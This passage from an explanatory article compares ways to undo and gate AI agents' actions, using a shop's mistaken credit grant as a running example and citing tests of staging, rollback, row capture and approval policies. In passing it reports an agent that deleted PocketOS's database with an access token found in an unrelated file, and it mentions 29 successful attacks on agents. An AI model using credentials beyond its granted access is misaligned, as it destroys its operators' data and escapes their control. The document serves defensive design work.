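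Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows to compare Cordon with nine kinds of existing defence, including permission rules, sandboxes and output filters. They tried each kind on five workflows:

| | Stopped in time | Noticed afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Cordon may not stop every mistake in practice, despite its perfect score. The researchers wrote the workflows and their own versions of the competing defences, and chose risks that Cordon was designed to detect, such as leaked secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions. A company that combined several existing defences might also stop more than any one of them did.

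None of the workflows involves a mistake like the shop's. Cordon would hold the grant of 500 until the end of the task, so the customer couldn't spend it before then. But it would then release the grant unless a rule checked the amount against the 50 in the instruction.

Cordon did well at undoing local changes. In 15 trials, the researchers let an agent's step go wrong, rolled it back, and checked whether the task could continue. With Cordon, the task could continue in all 15 trials, and the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences behind, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git reset and clean-up worked in 12 trials but failed when the step had changed a file's permissions.

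Approvals account for most of the extra time. The mean time per workflow rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when somebody approved every request in the risky workflows, with one approval per workflow. It fell to 23.6 seconds when somebody rejected those requests, because the agents stopped sooner.

Scores on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, were 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, both scores were 100%. These results suggest that Cordon doesn't interfere with ordinary tasks. They aren't evidence about undo because, as *Always-On Agents* points out, τ-bench checks whether an action was correct, not whether anyone could trace and reverse a wrong one.

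Holding effects back doesn't suit every task. Lyu and colleagues object that an agent repairing a live cluster has to make a change and see the result before deciding what to do next.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise. The system runs reversible outside actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails, but holds irreversible ones until the end. For example, an agent could book a flight immediately if the airline accepts cancellations. The method depends on labelling each action correctly, and the researchers claim protection only for correctly labelled irreversible actions.

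Cordon's guarantees cover only operations that go through it and have effects it can observe. It either blocks unsupported tools or records that they crossed its boundary. If the computer crashes partway through a command, a person has to review what happened. Cordon can do no more about an email it has released than the shop can.

### Capturing rows instead of events

Row-level capture needs the fewest changes, because the database records the old and new values of each row and the agent's tools stay as they are. It also records writes that bypass the tools, so it would have captured the agent overwriting a balance of 100 with 600, which the shop's event log did not record.

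To undo that change, staff could put the old value back on condition that nobody has changed the row since:

```text
set balance to 100
where account = 71 and balance = 600
```

Waghmare and Sufi tested updates of this kind. The updates restored the row and left later changes to other rows intact. If somebody had changed the same row in the meantime, the update matched no rows and changed nothing.

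In the shop, the update would work only until the customer bought something. A purchase of 120 lowers the balance from 600 to 480, which no longer matches the update's condition. The condition stops the update from overwriting the purchase, but the mistake remains. Staff have to find out why the balance fell before they can correct it, and the captured row doesn't contain the reason. Microsoft recommends event sourcing for recording "intent, purpose, or reason", with event types such as "Moved home" instead of a new address in a table.

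Restoring something larger than a row is riskier. In tests on small text files, Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file after a colleague had edited it, and the colleague's work was lost all eight times. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

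Dilger says his clients never use their temporal tables, which keep earlier versions of a database's rows. That is a weak reason to do without them, since a company may rarely need old values until an agent overwrites the current ones.

### Comparing the options

The effort ratings in this table are rough, because they depend on how many tools a company has and how well it understands them.

| | Event-sourced tool | Proxy with reversals | Staging, as in Cordon | Row-level capture |
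|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Changes made through the tool's commands | Calls made through the proxy | Operations it can intercept and observe | Any write to the captured tables |
| What meaning it keeps | Business events, plus any reasons that developers store | Tool names, inputs and results | Tool calls and the links between their results | Old and new values |
| External effects | Records requests and outcomes; needs separate compensation | Compensates if a reversing call exists | Holds them until the task passes its checks | Doesn't record them |
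| Effort | High: new write path, event formats and projections | Medium: a reversal for each tool | Medium: a description of each tool's effects, plus rules | Low: database settings and storage |
| What stays irreversible | Sent emails, disclosures, money that nobody will return | The same, plus changes whose saved data is gone | Anything already released, unless compensation works | Anything outside the tables |

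Event sourcing is the best of these options for the shop's credit accounts, because mistakes there cost money, later purchases depend on the balances, and staff need to know why each balance changed. Row-level capture is probably enough for product descriptions.

### A mixed design

The shop can combine these methods by using event sourcing only for tools whose mistakes would be expensive. It then has to decide which tools those are and which actions need a person's approval. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each:

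| Class | Suggested policy | Possible example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act | Look up a balance |
| Restorable | Act, then tell someone | Edit an unpublished product description |
| Compensable at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Grant credit |
| Hard to recover | Ask every time | Refund a customer's card |
| Irreversible | Never act without a person's authorisation | Email a customer's purchase history |

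Waghmare and Sufi applied these classes to 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. They produced these draft labels with AI assistance. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample, also with AI suggestions, he chose the same class for only 75 of 148 tools and a more severe one for 67. A company should therefore classify its own tools, taking into account who can see each change and what backups exist.

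A fixed class may not suit an action whose consequences depend on the current state. *POLAR* (2026) instead calculates a reversibility score just before the agent acts, using recorded relations between actions. The tested version checked the planned calls against the current state but didn't simulate the resulting state.

The agent should also have no other access to the event-sourced systems. Smits would let agents append events but not update or delete anything. ESAA's rule is safer, because an agent that appends directly can skip the checks in `decide`. In the shop, the agent's login should let it send commands, and only the shop's program should be able to write to the event store and its projections. The shop also has to keep other credentials out of files the agent can read, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database found the access token it used in an unrelated file.

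Staff need to know which of the agent's tool calls caused which of the shop's events. Axoniq's *Domain-Aware AI Agents Need a System of Record* claims that a single stream containing both would always show this "without correlation work". Axoniq sells event-sourcing software, and the article reports no test of undo. If two agents work at the same time, one agent's tool call may come just before an event that the other caused, so the shop still needs to store the cause with each event, as it does with instruction 8812.

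Approvals can take up a lot of staff time. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval policies to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs. A policy that required approval for any action that could not be restored, and for sending data out after the agent had read some, would have produced 1,904 requests. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished uninterrupted. A policy that required approval only for high-severity actions would have produced 1,087 requests and let 312 of the 770 finish uninterrupted. But in a separate set of 29 successful attacks on agents, it would have required approval for the harmful action in only 9, compared with all 29 under the stricter policy.

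A budget reduces the number of approval requests for actions that the shop can compensate for. If the agent can grant each customer up to 100 in credit per day without asking, the intended credit of 50 goes through. A mistaken credit of 500 waits for a person, who can check it against the instruction before the customer receives an email. Cordon limits each approval to one action, one destination and a set time, and the shop should do the same so that an approval for 50 can't cover 500.

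If the agent grants a credit of 95 instead of 50, the amount is still within the budget, so nobody reviews it beforehand. Staff who find the mistake later can append a compensating event of 45. If the customer has already spent the credit, the shop loses at most 45.
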